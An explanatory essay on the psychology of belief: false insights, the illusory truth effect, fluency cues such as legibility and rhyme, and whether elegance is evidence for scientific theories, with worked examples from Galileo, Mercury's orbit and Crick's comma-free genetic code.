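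With 200 people, a study like this would usually detect a correlation of 0.2 but could easily miss a weaker one. It also looked specifically at false insights, whereas Webb and colleagues cite two studies in which people higher in schizotypy reported more aha moments on a creative task. Both findings could be right if such people have more aha moments of every kind but are no easier to lead into a false one. For now, people who think of themselves as careful reasoners have no good reason to assume they are immune to false insights.

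### From anagrams to research

The participants had little reason to care who owns the Cocos Islands. They saw each claim for a few seconds and rated it once, and the experimenters didn't ask again the next day. A brief change in a rating may not mean that their beliefs changed.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest the QAnon conspiracy theory as a possible real-life case, because its followers worked out vague clues for themselves. Webb and colleagues imagine a charismatic speaker who makes a talk more persuasive by slipping in moments of insight. These are reasonable guesses, but the anagram experiments don't test them. QAnon's followers also took each solved clue as evidence for the theory, whereas nobody takes unscrambling "illusion" as evidence about free will.

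Misattribution matters in research only if a researcher solves a problem that has little bearing on a larger claim while thinking about that claim. This must happen often. For example, an economist with a theory of inflation might spend an afternoon on a difficult equation until it suddenly works out. The algebra may be perfect, but that gives little reason to think the theory describes a real economy.

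To do harm, the extra confidence would also have to last, or lead the economist to decide in that moment that the theory needed no more testing. Otherwise, an effect that is gone after ten seconds is unlikely to mislead a researcher who comes back to the theory the next morning.

A likelihood ratio of 1.4 could tip a close decision, but it would raise the confidence of someone already at 90% only to 93%. Five such boosts would raise a person's confidence from 50% to 84% if each lasted until the next, but nobody has shown that they add up like this.

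False insights are a different risk, because the aha is about the wrong idea itself. A researcher who has read about one mechanism for months is a little like a student who has just studied ten gardening words. New data that roughly resemble the mechanism may suddenly seem to be an example of it. Expertise might help by making the researcher quicker to notice what doesn't fit, but the experiments used students and online volunteers, so they didn't test this.

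Unlike the students, who couldn't go back to the anagram, researchers can go back to their data. But that only helps if they are willing to see the mistake. In the experiment reported in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, people compared their own solutions with the correct ones and marked themselves right or wrong. They sometimes marked a wrong solution as right, and their aha ratings for those solutions averaged 3.29, compared with 2.44 for the wrong solutions they marked as wrong. Some may have felt so sure that they barely read the correct answer.

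## Does ease of processing make a claim more believable?

Hearing a claim again can make it seem truer, even without an aha moment or new evidence. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. Few college students would have known the answers. One of the false statements, which *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

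The students rated how true statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and stayed the same for the others. Psychologists call this rise the illusory truth effect.

Researchers measure the illusory truth effect either by comparing a person's ratings of the same statement on two occasions or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and found an effect of d = 0.39 between the two occasions and about 0.5 between repeated and new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that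 some small studies with weak results were not published. Correcting for this gave an effect of 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

That figure is an average across very different studies. For news headlines the effect was only 0.17, possibly because many of those studies didn't choose headlines that were hard to judge. It was not reliably larger for true statements than for false ones, so repetition doesn't help people tell them apart.

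The effect of repetition was still 0.25 in studies that waited more than a week before asking for ratings, and *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites evidence that it can last a month. By contrast, when Laukkonen and colleagues had people solve an anagram ten seconds before reading a claim, solving it barely raised the claim's rating. In everyday life, repetition is therefore more likely to change what people believe than an unrelated aha moment is.

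### Repeating what people know to be false

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made both well-known and obscure statements seem truer. The statements included facts and falsehoods, and multiple-choice questions at the end measured what each person knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people have no better way to judge a claim, so someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would not be swayed by hearing twice that the Atlantic is.

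People may still have remembered the Pacific, since a false statement can gain some credibility and still seem false to most people. When people have the right answer in memory but keep hearing the wrong one, they might search their memory and judge the statement by how easy it is to process only if they find nothing. Or they might sometimes call an easy statement true without searching at all.

These two possibilities affect accuracy differently. Suppose people know the answer for half of all statements and otherwise guess "true" half the time. They will call 75% of new true statements true, and 25% of new false ones. Suppose also that whenever they consult the ease of a repeated statement, it leads them to answer "true" one time in five. If they search their memory first, they will call 80% of repeated true statements true and 30% of repeated false ones. The gap is still 50 percentage points,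 so they say "true" more often but are no worse at telling truth from falsehood. If they consult ease first, the figures are 80% and 40%, and the gap shrinks to 40 points because they ignore some of what they know.

Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the account in which ease comes first. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both accounts in three experiments with 170 to 240 people each. When they paid people for correct answers, the original memory-first account didn't fit the data. A revised version, which assumes that people may recognize truths more easily than they refute falsehoods, fitted better, and they couldn't rule it out.

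*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) similarly revises and supports the memory-first account. In one experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd statements. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the absurd statements, roughly as expected if knowledge usually outweighs repetition.

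In another experiment, people read a hint before each statement. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before judging the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made people much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The memory-first account doesn't easily explain this, though it still fitted the data better than its rival. It remains unsettled whether people consult ease or memory first. But even absurd statements became slightly more believable when repeated, so knowledge seems to protect people only partly.

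### Clear print and rhyme

If repeated claims are convincing because they are easy to process, then other ways of making a claim easier to process should also make it more convincing. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by varying legibility. They showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in easily read blue or red and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often. Because the colours were unrelated to whether the statements were true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of processing affects judgments of truth even without repetition. The effect was small, at about d = 0.13.

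The effect of legibility on belief may be smaller still. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which colour contrast made no difference to judgments of truth. A sudden switch from hard to easy text didn't make statements more convincing either. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier as intended. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought. Repeating a false claim would do far more to make it believable than printing it clearly.

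Rhyme may also make a statement easier to process. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, showed people unfamiliar sayings either in their original rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", or reworded to keep the meaning but not the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". People found both versions equally comprehensible but thought the rhyming ones were more accurate.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people judge truth partly by aesthetic qualities. A more mundane possibility is that rhyme makes a sentence sound like an old proverb, whereas the unrhymed "Woes unite enemies" sounds newly made up. Readers have some reason to give more credit to a saying that seems to have survived for centuries, even if this particular one is wrong.

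### Ease, familiarity or coherence?

The most common explanation of the illusory truth effect is that people find a repeated statement easy to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The ease may feel slightly pleasant. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, recorded the facial muscles of 75 people as they judged new and repeated statements. Repetition produced facial signs of emotion, and these signs predicted which statements people would call true.

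*Is it all about the feeling?* tested whether a feeling causes a judgment or only accompanies it. The experimenters gave some people another explanation for any change in how they felt, and repetition then had a significantly smaller effect on their judgments. This would make sense if people had been treating the feeling as evidence, since they had less reason to do so once they could attribute it to something else.

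Familiarity, rather than ease, could also be what convinces people. Dark blue type makes a sentence easy to read, but it doesn't make readers feel they have heard the sentence before. If familiarity is what matters, repetition should make a claim more believable and colour should not, which is close to what the recent studies found.

A third explanation, the referential theory, is that people judge a statement by how many consistent links they find in memory between the things it mentions. These are things they already know about, such as a town and a country, and repetition strengthens the links between them.

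Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, tested the referential theory with conclusions that people had never read but could infer from statements they had. For instance, someone who reads that one river is longer than a second, and that the second is longer than a third, can infer that the first is longer than the third. People gave extra credence to such conclusions, but also to ones that didn't follow, much as someone who reads that Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cara's might then find it plausible that Ann is Cara's mother. The result favours the referential theory because the conclusions were new, but it isn't decisive, since the names in them had appeared before and may have been easier to read for that reason.

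These explanations may each be partly right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used people's response times to separate the stages of a judgment. Repetition made people read statements faster and biased them towards answering "true". It also seemed to make them gather evidence in a statement's favour faster, but this effect appeared only when the analysis included reading time.

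One reason to be careful about applying these experiments to ordinary reading is that ease may affect belief mainly by contrast. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect reliably occurs only when people see easy and hard statements together. Someone who reads only smooth prose may not notice that any particular claim is smooth. Ye and colleagues found only five estimates from experiments in which no participant judged both repeated and new statements, and the average of those estimates was too uncertain to show whether the contrast is necessary.

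Most experiments on repeated claims ask only about truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), which found an illusory truth effect in some language models but not others, points out that repetition can also make people like things more or think them more important. An experiment that asks only about truth can't show whether people have come to believe a claim or just feel more positive about it in general.

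### When repetition is a reason to believe

The psychologist Christian Unkelbach argues that people learn to trust ease of processing because, in their experience, statements that are easy to process tend to be true. If so, people should learn to distrust ease when easy statements tend to be false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach tested this by first having people judge statements in a learning phase where the easy ones tended to be false. Afterwards, they judged easy statements to be less true than hard ones. The learning also transferred between kinds of ease, as people who had learned that clearly printed statements tended to be false later distrusted statements they had seen before.

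*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth.

If most statements are true, that is a reason to believe a statement the first time you hear it. Hearing it again is further evidence only if true statements are repeated more often than false ones. They often are when people speak independently. If five witnesses saw the same red car, most will say it was red, while those who misremember it may each name a different colour.

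Suppose a person hears 1,000 different claims in a month. Of these, 800 are true, and the person hears 30% of the true ones more than once. The value of repetition as evidence depends on how many of the 200 false claims the person also hears more than once.

| False claims heard more than once | Repeated claims that are true | Claims heard only once that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 76% |
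| 30% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |

If a person hears 800 true claims and 200 false ones, and 30% of the true claims are repeated, the value of repetition as evidence depends on how many of the false claims are repeated. If 10% are, repetition is good evidence that a claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If 30% are, it is no evidence, and someone who believes repeated claims more is making the mistake that the experiments show. If 90% are, the person hears 240 true claims and 180 false ones repeatedly, and the likelihood ratio is one third. Four-fifths of the claims are still true, but one heard only once is now much more likely to be true than one heard repeatedly. A propagandist can create this situation by choosing a few lies and repeating them.

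*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* raises the same worry about advertisers, who can repeat a misleading claim until customers believe it. It found the effect both where people encountered a lot of advertising and where they encountered little, so more advertising did not seem to make them warier. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the effect was about the same size regardless of what share of an experiment's statements was true.

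People seem to adjust how much they trust repeated statements when told how reliable the statements are. Schmidt and Heck told some people that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. In the experiments that paid for correct answers, their model estimated that repetition alone led people to answer "true" about 5 to 8% of the time when they expected mostly falsehoods, and 22 to 26% of the time when they expected mostly truths. Schmidt and Heck treat this as a problem, because the estimate was supposed to measure ease, which shouldn't depend on what people expect. But Unkelbach's argument would predict it, because repetition deserves more trust where most claims are true. Readers of propaganda, however, aren't told what share of it is false.

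### The failure of hard-to-read fonts

In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems were in a font that was hard to read. They proposed that the effort of reading made people less sure of themselves, which prompted them to think again instead of giving the first answer that came to mind. The idea was popular, partly because changing a font seemed like an easy way to improve people's thinking.

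*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers had difficulty replicating the finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve more problems. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved.

*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* also criticizes how these studies scored reasoning. They counted correct answers, which depend on both the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones and a general readiness to accept or reject arguments. A hard-to-read font might make readers suspicious, so that they reject more arguments, both valid and invalid. If most of the arguments in a test are invalid, those readers will score higher without reasoning any better.

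There was never much reason to expect a hard-to-read font to help people find mistakes. It makes the whole text harder to read, including the correct parts, so it doesn't show where an error might be. Readers who slow down still need to know what to look for.

### From sentences to explanations

Anyone can look up whether Osorno is in Chile, but an explanation is harder to check because the reader has to judge both whether it is true and whether they have understood it. People can badly overestimate how much they understand, and Wiley and Miller argue that ease of processing is a poorer guide to understanding than to memory.

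In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because many people had found that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for devices than for facts such as the names of capital cities, or for the plots of films.

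One reason they gave is that people can see or picture a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that explanations have no obvious end. Someone who tries to name the capital of Australia soon finds out whether they can, but someone who tries to explain how a toilet works can easily stop at "the handle lets the water out" and think they have explained it.

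Irrelevant information can also make an explanation more appealing. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others only restated the finding in different words. The researchers added irrelevant information about the brain to some of each kind. People without training in neuroscience and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with this addition, but experts did not.

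Ease probably can't explain that result, since talk of brain circuits makes a paragraph harder to read. Adding it may have made the bad explanations look like good science, which often does describe an underlying mechanism. As with rhyme, readers may have been relying on a sign that is usually somewhat informative.

Nguyen argues that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop inquiring, and this also applies to explanations. People who understand a subject can sort new cases quickly, see connections between them, and produce explanations they can pass on to others. This feels good, and a system of ideas can give its users the same feeling without the understanding.

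Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical measures used by large institutions. Someone who believes that one hidden group controls world events can explain a bank failure or an election result within seconds, and each explanation seems to confirm how much they understand. A university ranking reduces the difficult question of what makes an education good to a number, so anyone can compare two universities at a glance. Even a ranking that is accurate about what it measures can mislead, because a student who finds the comparison so clear may never ask whether it measures what they care about.

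This is a philosophical argument, and none of these experiments measured when people stopped inquiring. Rozenblit and Keil's results support one of its premises, that people can feel they understand something before they actually do. A critic could reply that clarity sometimes encourages inquiry, because people enjoy applying an idea they have just grasped to new cases. But this may not help if they only look for more things the idea can explain. Asking people to write out how a zip works exposes a gap in their understanding because they thought they could explain it and find that they can't. Asking a conspiracy theorist for an explanation would reveal less, because they can easily produce one, than asking for a prediction, such as which bank will fail next.

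## Is elegance evidence that a theory is true?

In 1608, Galileo released a ball from different heights on a sloping plane and measured how far it flew after leaving the slope. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares two equations for seven of these measurements. A quadratic equation with three adjustable numbers comes close to all seven. A sixth-degree equation with seven adjustable numbers matches them exactly, but it gives implausible distances for balls released from much higher up, and neither Galileo nor a modern student would have considered it.

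An equation with seven adjustable numbers can exactly match any seven measurements like Galileo's, so its exact match is no evidence that it is true. The quadratic could easily have failed to fit, so its success is some evidence that it describes how balls really move. The best argument for trusting elegance is that a theory that accounts for many observations with few assumptions has had many chances to go wrong.

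### Sharp predictions

Jefferys and Berger also discuss a coin that keeps landing heads. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a coin with two heads always does, so ten heads favour the two-headed coin by a likelihood ratio of 1,024. If one coin in 1,000 has two heads, the odds that this is one of them rise from 1:999 to slightly better than even. A single tail would have ruled out a two-headed coin, whereas a fair coin can produce any sequence.

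The two-headed-coin theory gains so much because it makes a sharp prediction, and a sharp prediction doesn't have to be elegant. Suppose someone writes down HTTHTHHHTH before the tosses and the coin lands in that order. The theory that they knew the sequence gains the same factor of 1,024 over the theory that they were lucky. If they write it down afterwards, the theory gains nothing, since they could have written down any of the 1,024 possible sequences.

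People can call a theory simple because it has few parts or because it is compatible with few outcomes. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues point out in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that a theory can be simple in one sense but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is compatible with few outcomes. A correct prediction would support it as much as it would support an equally precise theory with fewer parts.

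Mercury's orbit gives a more realistic calculation. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and by the 1920s astronomers had measured a shift of 41.6 arcseconds per century, give or take 2, that Newton's theory couldn't explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's general relativity predicts about 43, and nothing in the theory can be adjusted to change that number. A rival idea kept Newton's theory but let gravity weaken with distance at a slightly different rate, which astronomers could choose to fit Mercury.

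Suppose that before anyone measured the shift, the adjustable theory made every value from −100 to +100 arcseconds equally likely. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the chances of measuring a value within half an arcsecond of 41.6 are as follows.

| Theory | Chance |
|---|---|
| General relativity | 16% |
| Adjustable theory, with the rate chosen afterwards to fit | 20% |
| Adjustable theory, before anyone looked | 0.5% |

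The adjustable theory fits better after adjustment, but it spread its probability over 200 arcseconds, so the measurement favours Einstein by a factor of about 31. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a physics course, calls the penalty for this spread an Ockham factor, after Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The penalty depends on the range we assume. If the adjustable theory had allowed only shifts from 0 to 50 arcseconds, the factor favouring Einstein would be about 8.

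Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra shift for more than 50 years when Einstein explained it. If everyone is already certain of a fact, the rules of probability seem to imply that it can't support a new theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) gives Mercury as one of the best-known cases. A sensible reply is that a known fact can still support a theory if nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit it, and general relativity has no number that Einstein could have set to suit Mercury. Still, he knew the answer he needed, and an earlier version of his theory had given only 18 arcseconds. He might have kept revising until something matched, so a factor of 31 is somewhat too high.

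### Shorter descriptions

Another way to make the case for simplicity is to treat a theory as a way of compressing data. On the principle of minimum description length, the best theory is the one that allows the shortest complete description of what people observed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the length in two parts:

total length = length of the theory + sum of −log₂(probability the theory gave to each observation).

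If we assume a coin is fair, each toss takes one bit to record, because heads and tails are equally likely. If we assume it is two-headed, the tosses take no bits, because the result is certain, but the theory itself takes about 10 bits to state, because it is true of only one coin in 1,000. After ten heads, the two descriptions are equally long. After twenty, the fair-coin description takes 20 bits and the two-headed description still takes 10. This is the earlier calculation in different units, since a saving of 10 bits corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

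The shortest description can still be misleading. Marty and colleagues give the example of a computer learning to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. The background is an easy clue, but it fails for a duck on a lawn. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits of error to correct per photograph, while a rule based on feathers and beaks takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The background rule gives the shorter total description for fewer than 5,000 photographs. In their experiments with handwritten digits and misleading colours, neural networks changed which clues they used much as this trade-off predicts. Someone with little data may therefore find that a false theory gives a shorter total description than the true one.

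### A taste for what has worked

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister proposed that when theories with some property, such as symmetry, keep making correct predictions, scientists come to find that property beautiful in new theories. He called this the aesthetic induction. It would explain why many physicists first found quantum mechanics repellent and later generations found it beautiful.

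If McAllister is right, a scientist's sense of beauty roughly reflects which kinds of theories have succeeded before, and it would be foolish to ignore it. But those successes were on problems that scientists have already solved. Astronomers had good reason to like circular orbits, which had served them for centuries, but this preference counted against Kepler's ellipses, which were correct. The philosopher Theo Kuipers has also linked the aesthetic induction to the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Students encounter successful theories most often, so they might find those theories beautiful partly because they are familiar.

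### Lovely theories that fail

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that theorists in fundamental physics have relied on beauty for decades with little success. Her main example is supersymmetry, which pairs every known kind of particle with an undiscovered partner. Many physicists thought it too beautiful to be wrong and expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found none of the partners.

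Supersymmetry is a good test of which part of elegance matters, because it is beautiful but easy to adjust. Its central symmetry is striking, but even the minimal version adds about 100 adjustable numbers, including the masses of the partner particles it predicts. When experiments didn't find these particles, theorists could suppose that they were heavier. Supersymmetry has much of general relativity's beauty, but general relativity's success was impressive because that theory left little room for such adjustments.

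Hossenfelder also criticizes "naturalness", the expectation that a good theory won't contain unexplained numbers that are extremely large or small. To call such a number improbable, a physicist needs to know how probable other values were, and nobody can observe many universes to find out. The Mercury calculation has a milder form of the same weakness, since someone had to choose the range from −100 to +100.

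In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence best supports, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory may explain a great deal but be very unlikely. Lipton thought that loveliness is often a guide to likeliness. But he took seriously what he called Voltaire's objection, that we have no clear reason to expect to live in the loveliest of all possible worlds.

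People remember successful theories more than failed ones, so the elegance of many great theories doesn't show that elegant theories are usually true. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms are knotted rings in an invisible fluid, with a different knot for each element. The idea was beautiful but wrong, and few people outside the history of science have heard of it.

Suppose scientists propose 300 elegant theories and 100 plain ones, and 5% of each turn out to be true. There will be 15 true elegant theories and 5 true plain ones, so three-quarters of the theories in the textbooks will be elegant, even though elegance had no bearing on which were true. Scientists also make theories more elegant after they succeed. Maxwell's 1865 paper on electromagnetism had 20 equations, and Oliver Heaviside later produced the four that physicists admire.

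### Does Ockham's razor already justify the preference?

In an online discussion of Hossenfelder's book, one reader asked whether treating beauty as evidence just restates Ockham's razor. One reply was that beauty is a hint and an inspiration, but not evidence. A more useful reply was that the razor makes simpler explanations more probable, but the simplest one may still be improbable.

How much Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation depends on how quickly probability falls as explanations get more complex. Suppose we list every possible explanation in order of complexity. If each is half as probable as the one before, the simplest has a 50% chance of being true. If each is only 1% less probable than the one before, the simplest has a 1% chance, and the first 69 together have about a 50% chance of including the true one. Both lists obey the razor, so it can justify some preference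 for simple theories but doesn't determine how strong that preference should be.

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when a rule that fits past cases will also fit new ones. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the theory supports a preference for simple classes of models, but that this support doesn't extend to simple individual models.

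One of their examples is a shopper predicting from colour and softness whether a mango will be good. The class of models is the set of rules the shopper will consider. Suppose there are ten, and the shopper tries 1,000 mangoes picked at random. A standard calculation shows that, with 95% probability, every rule's error rate on those mangoes will be within about 5.5 percentage points of its error rate on mangoes in general. With a million rules, the margin grows to 9.4 points, because some rules will look good by luck. If the shopper will consider any rule at all, there is no such guarantee.

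This calculation takes into account the number of rules but not their form. Ten very complicated rules would come with the same guarantee as ten elegant ones, provided the shopper chose them before tasting the mangoes. Elegant rules have an advantage only because there are fewer of them.

Sterkenburg and colleagues add that an individual model has no fixed degree of simplicity, because the length of its description depends on the language. The equation of a spiral can be very short in terms of angles and distances from the centre, but messy in terms of horizontal and vertical positions. Counting adjustable numbers is not a reliable measure of simplicity either. A family of sine waves with one adjustable number looks simple but is extremely flexible, because the waves can wiggle fast enough to separate any number of suitably placed points in every possible way.

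Sterkenburg and colleagues question a popular explanation of why large neural networks work. These networks can fit even randomly labelled pictures, so the class of models they can learn is complex, yet they often predict well on real data. Several researchers suggest that the networks tend to pick simple models among all those that fit the data, and they call this Occam's razor. The classical theory gives guarantees for small classes of models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no similar theorem showing that a simple individual model is more likely to succeed on new cases. Some results do give guarantees for models with short descriptions, but they are useful only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in a language chosen beforehand. That may well be true of photographs, but it is an assumption about photographs that an appeal to Occam's razor doesn't prove.

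### The code without commas

In the 1950s, biologists knew that DNA contains four kinds of base, which they write as letters, and that proteins are made of 20 standard amino acids. They didn't know how the letters specify the amino acids. Pairs of letters give only 16 combinations, which is too few, and triplets give 64, which seemed far too many.

Crick, Griffith and Orgel offered an explanation in *Comma-less Codes* (1956), which they published in a journal the next year. A triplet code is ambiguous unless it is clear where each word starts. The letters ACGGAC could be the words ACG and GAC, or CGG with parts of other words on either side. They supposed that only certain triplets have meaning, chosen so that any reading that starts in the wrong place produces nonsense. They then asked how many words such a code could have.

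AAA can't be a word, because writing it twice gives AAAAAA, which also contains AAA starting from the second or third letter. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU (RNA uses U where DNA uses T). That leaves 60 triplets, which fall into 20 groups of three that are rotations of each other, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. *Comma-Free Codes* (1958), a mathematical paper on the general problem, shows that at most one triplet from each group can be a word. For example, writing ACG twice gives ACGACG, which contains both CGA and GAC. So the code can have at most 20 words.

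Crick and colleagues also showed that 20 is possible. One way is to accept every triplet whose middle letter comes later in the alphabet than its first letter and no earlier than its last. Exactly 20 triplets meet this rule, and a reader who starts one or two letters late sees only triplets that break it. Starting one letter late, the reader sees the last two letters of an accepted triplet first, so the middle letter never comes later than the first. Starting two letters late, the reader sees the first two letters of an accepted triplet last, so the last letter always comes later than the middle one.

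The argument uses hardly any chemistry and has no adjustable numbers, yet it gives 20, the number found in nature. "20 became the magic number", the biologist Sydney Brenner told Goldstein (2018), in *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*. If a scheme gave 20, people assumed it had to contain some truth.

But the match was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* recounts that the physicist George Gamow had already proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes in DNA, and that there were 20 kinds of hole. The two codes contradict each other, so at least one of the matches was a coincidence. Theorists knew which number they wanted and could discard any scheme that didn't give it. If an arbitrary scheme has a 5% chance of giving 20, the chance that at least one of 20 schemes will do so is 64%. The comma-free code had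 no numbers to adjust, but its inventors could still choose which puzzle to base it on.

They were also fairly well calibrated. The 1956 note ends with the remark that the result might conceivably matter to biology but "in any case it makes a nice problem". Crick later wrote that the idea might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter". The idea's appeal seems to have affected what he worked on more than what he said he believed. Goldstein notes that Crick had thought of codes with several triplets for the same amino acid as early as 1955, but still clung to solutions that gave exactly 20 words.

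The theory did make risky predictions about other things. It left 44 of the 64 triplets without a meaning, so most mutations should turn a word into nonsense, as Brenner explains in Web of Stories' *Sense and nonsense*. It also implied that a strand made of one repeated letter would have no meaning.

Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, tried such a strand. They added artificial RNA made only of Us to a bacterial extract that could build proteins, along with the radioactive amino acid phenylalanine. The radioactivity of the resulting protein rose from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram. They hadn't yet established how many letters specify an amino acid. But if the code uses triplets, a strand of Us contains only UUU, so UUU had to mean phenylalanine, and the comma-free code was wrong. A late addition to the paper reported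 that a strand of Cs did the same for the amino acid proline.

In the real code, 61 triplets specify amino acids and three mean "stop". *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007) reports that only about one in 20 single-letter mutations creates a new stop. The cell's machinery also solves the punctuation problem much more plainly, by starting at a particular place and reading three letters at a time. Crick and colleagues had mentioned nearly this possibility in 1956 but set it aside because there was no evidence for or against it.

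### An elegant idea that survived

Crick's better-known elegant idea about DNA was the double helix, which he and James Watson described in 1953. It has two strands, and each letter on one strand fits a particular partner on the other. They noticed that this pairing suggested a way to copy DNA. If the strands separate, each can serve as a template for a new matching strand.

In 1958, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published a test of the template idea, which holds that each new DNA helix keeps one old strand. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy too, then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. If the template idea is right, all the DNA should be of intermediate weight after one round of copying, and half should be intermediate and half light after two. If the old helix instead stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one, the first round should produce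 separate heavy and light DNA. After both rounds, they found what the template idea predicted.

Before these experiments, the template idea and the comma-free code were both short, ingenious and satisfying, but the evidence for them differed. Watson and Crick's template idea predicted a result that nobody had yet seen, and it left little room to explain away a different one. The number 20 was already well known when the comma-free code was devised, so matching it hardly tested the code.

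Elegance is evidence for a theory mainly when it limits which results the theory could have fit. Adjustable numbers are the most obvious source of freedom to fit results, but a choice among many schemes also adds freedom, even if each scheme is rigid. Fixing the theory before seeing the data is the simplest safeguard against both. Symmetry, a brief formula and a startling numerical match are mostly just pleasing. They are evidence only to the extent that they limit that freedom, or that similar theories have a good record in the same field.

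That record can differ greatly between fields. In *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, an interview recorded in 1993, Crick said that beauty is probably a good guide to very basic problems in physics but a poorer one in most of biology, because evolution produces very complicated things. He thought DNA looks simple because it goes back nearly to the origins of life, when things had to be simple. The machinery that copies it is much messier. Cells start a new stretch with a bit of RNA, add DNA to the end, then cut the RNA out and fill the gap.

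## When should a pleasing conclusion get more scrutiny than a plain one?

Crick trusted beauty more in physics than in biology, but even a physicist with a beautiful theory has to decide whether to spend another month looking for a mistake. That decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as well as how likely the theory is to be wrong. An error in a drug dose can kill someone the same day, whereas one about distant galaxies may harm nobody.

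A check is worth making when

chance of error × harm of acting on the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check.

Suppose a café owner is about to spend £10,000 on moving to another street, because a friend has a neat theory about where people like to drink coffee. There is a 30% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the owner will lose the money. Counting passers-by for a week would cost £500 and would expose the mistake half the time. The count is worth 0.3 × £10,000 × 0.5 = £1,500, three times what it costs. If the owner could instead try the new street with a rented cart for £1,000, the count would be worth only £150, and it would be better to rent the cart. (The formula assumes that the check never rejects a true claim and that the owner would stay put if the count came out badly.)

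In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly separates how long to examine an argument from what to believe. Having a flight to catch can be a practical reason not to examine the argument for another hour, but how confident you should be normally depends on your evidence, not on the flight.

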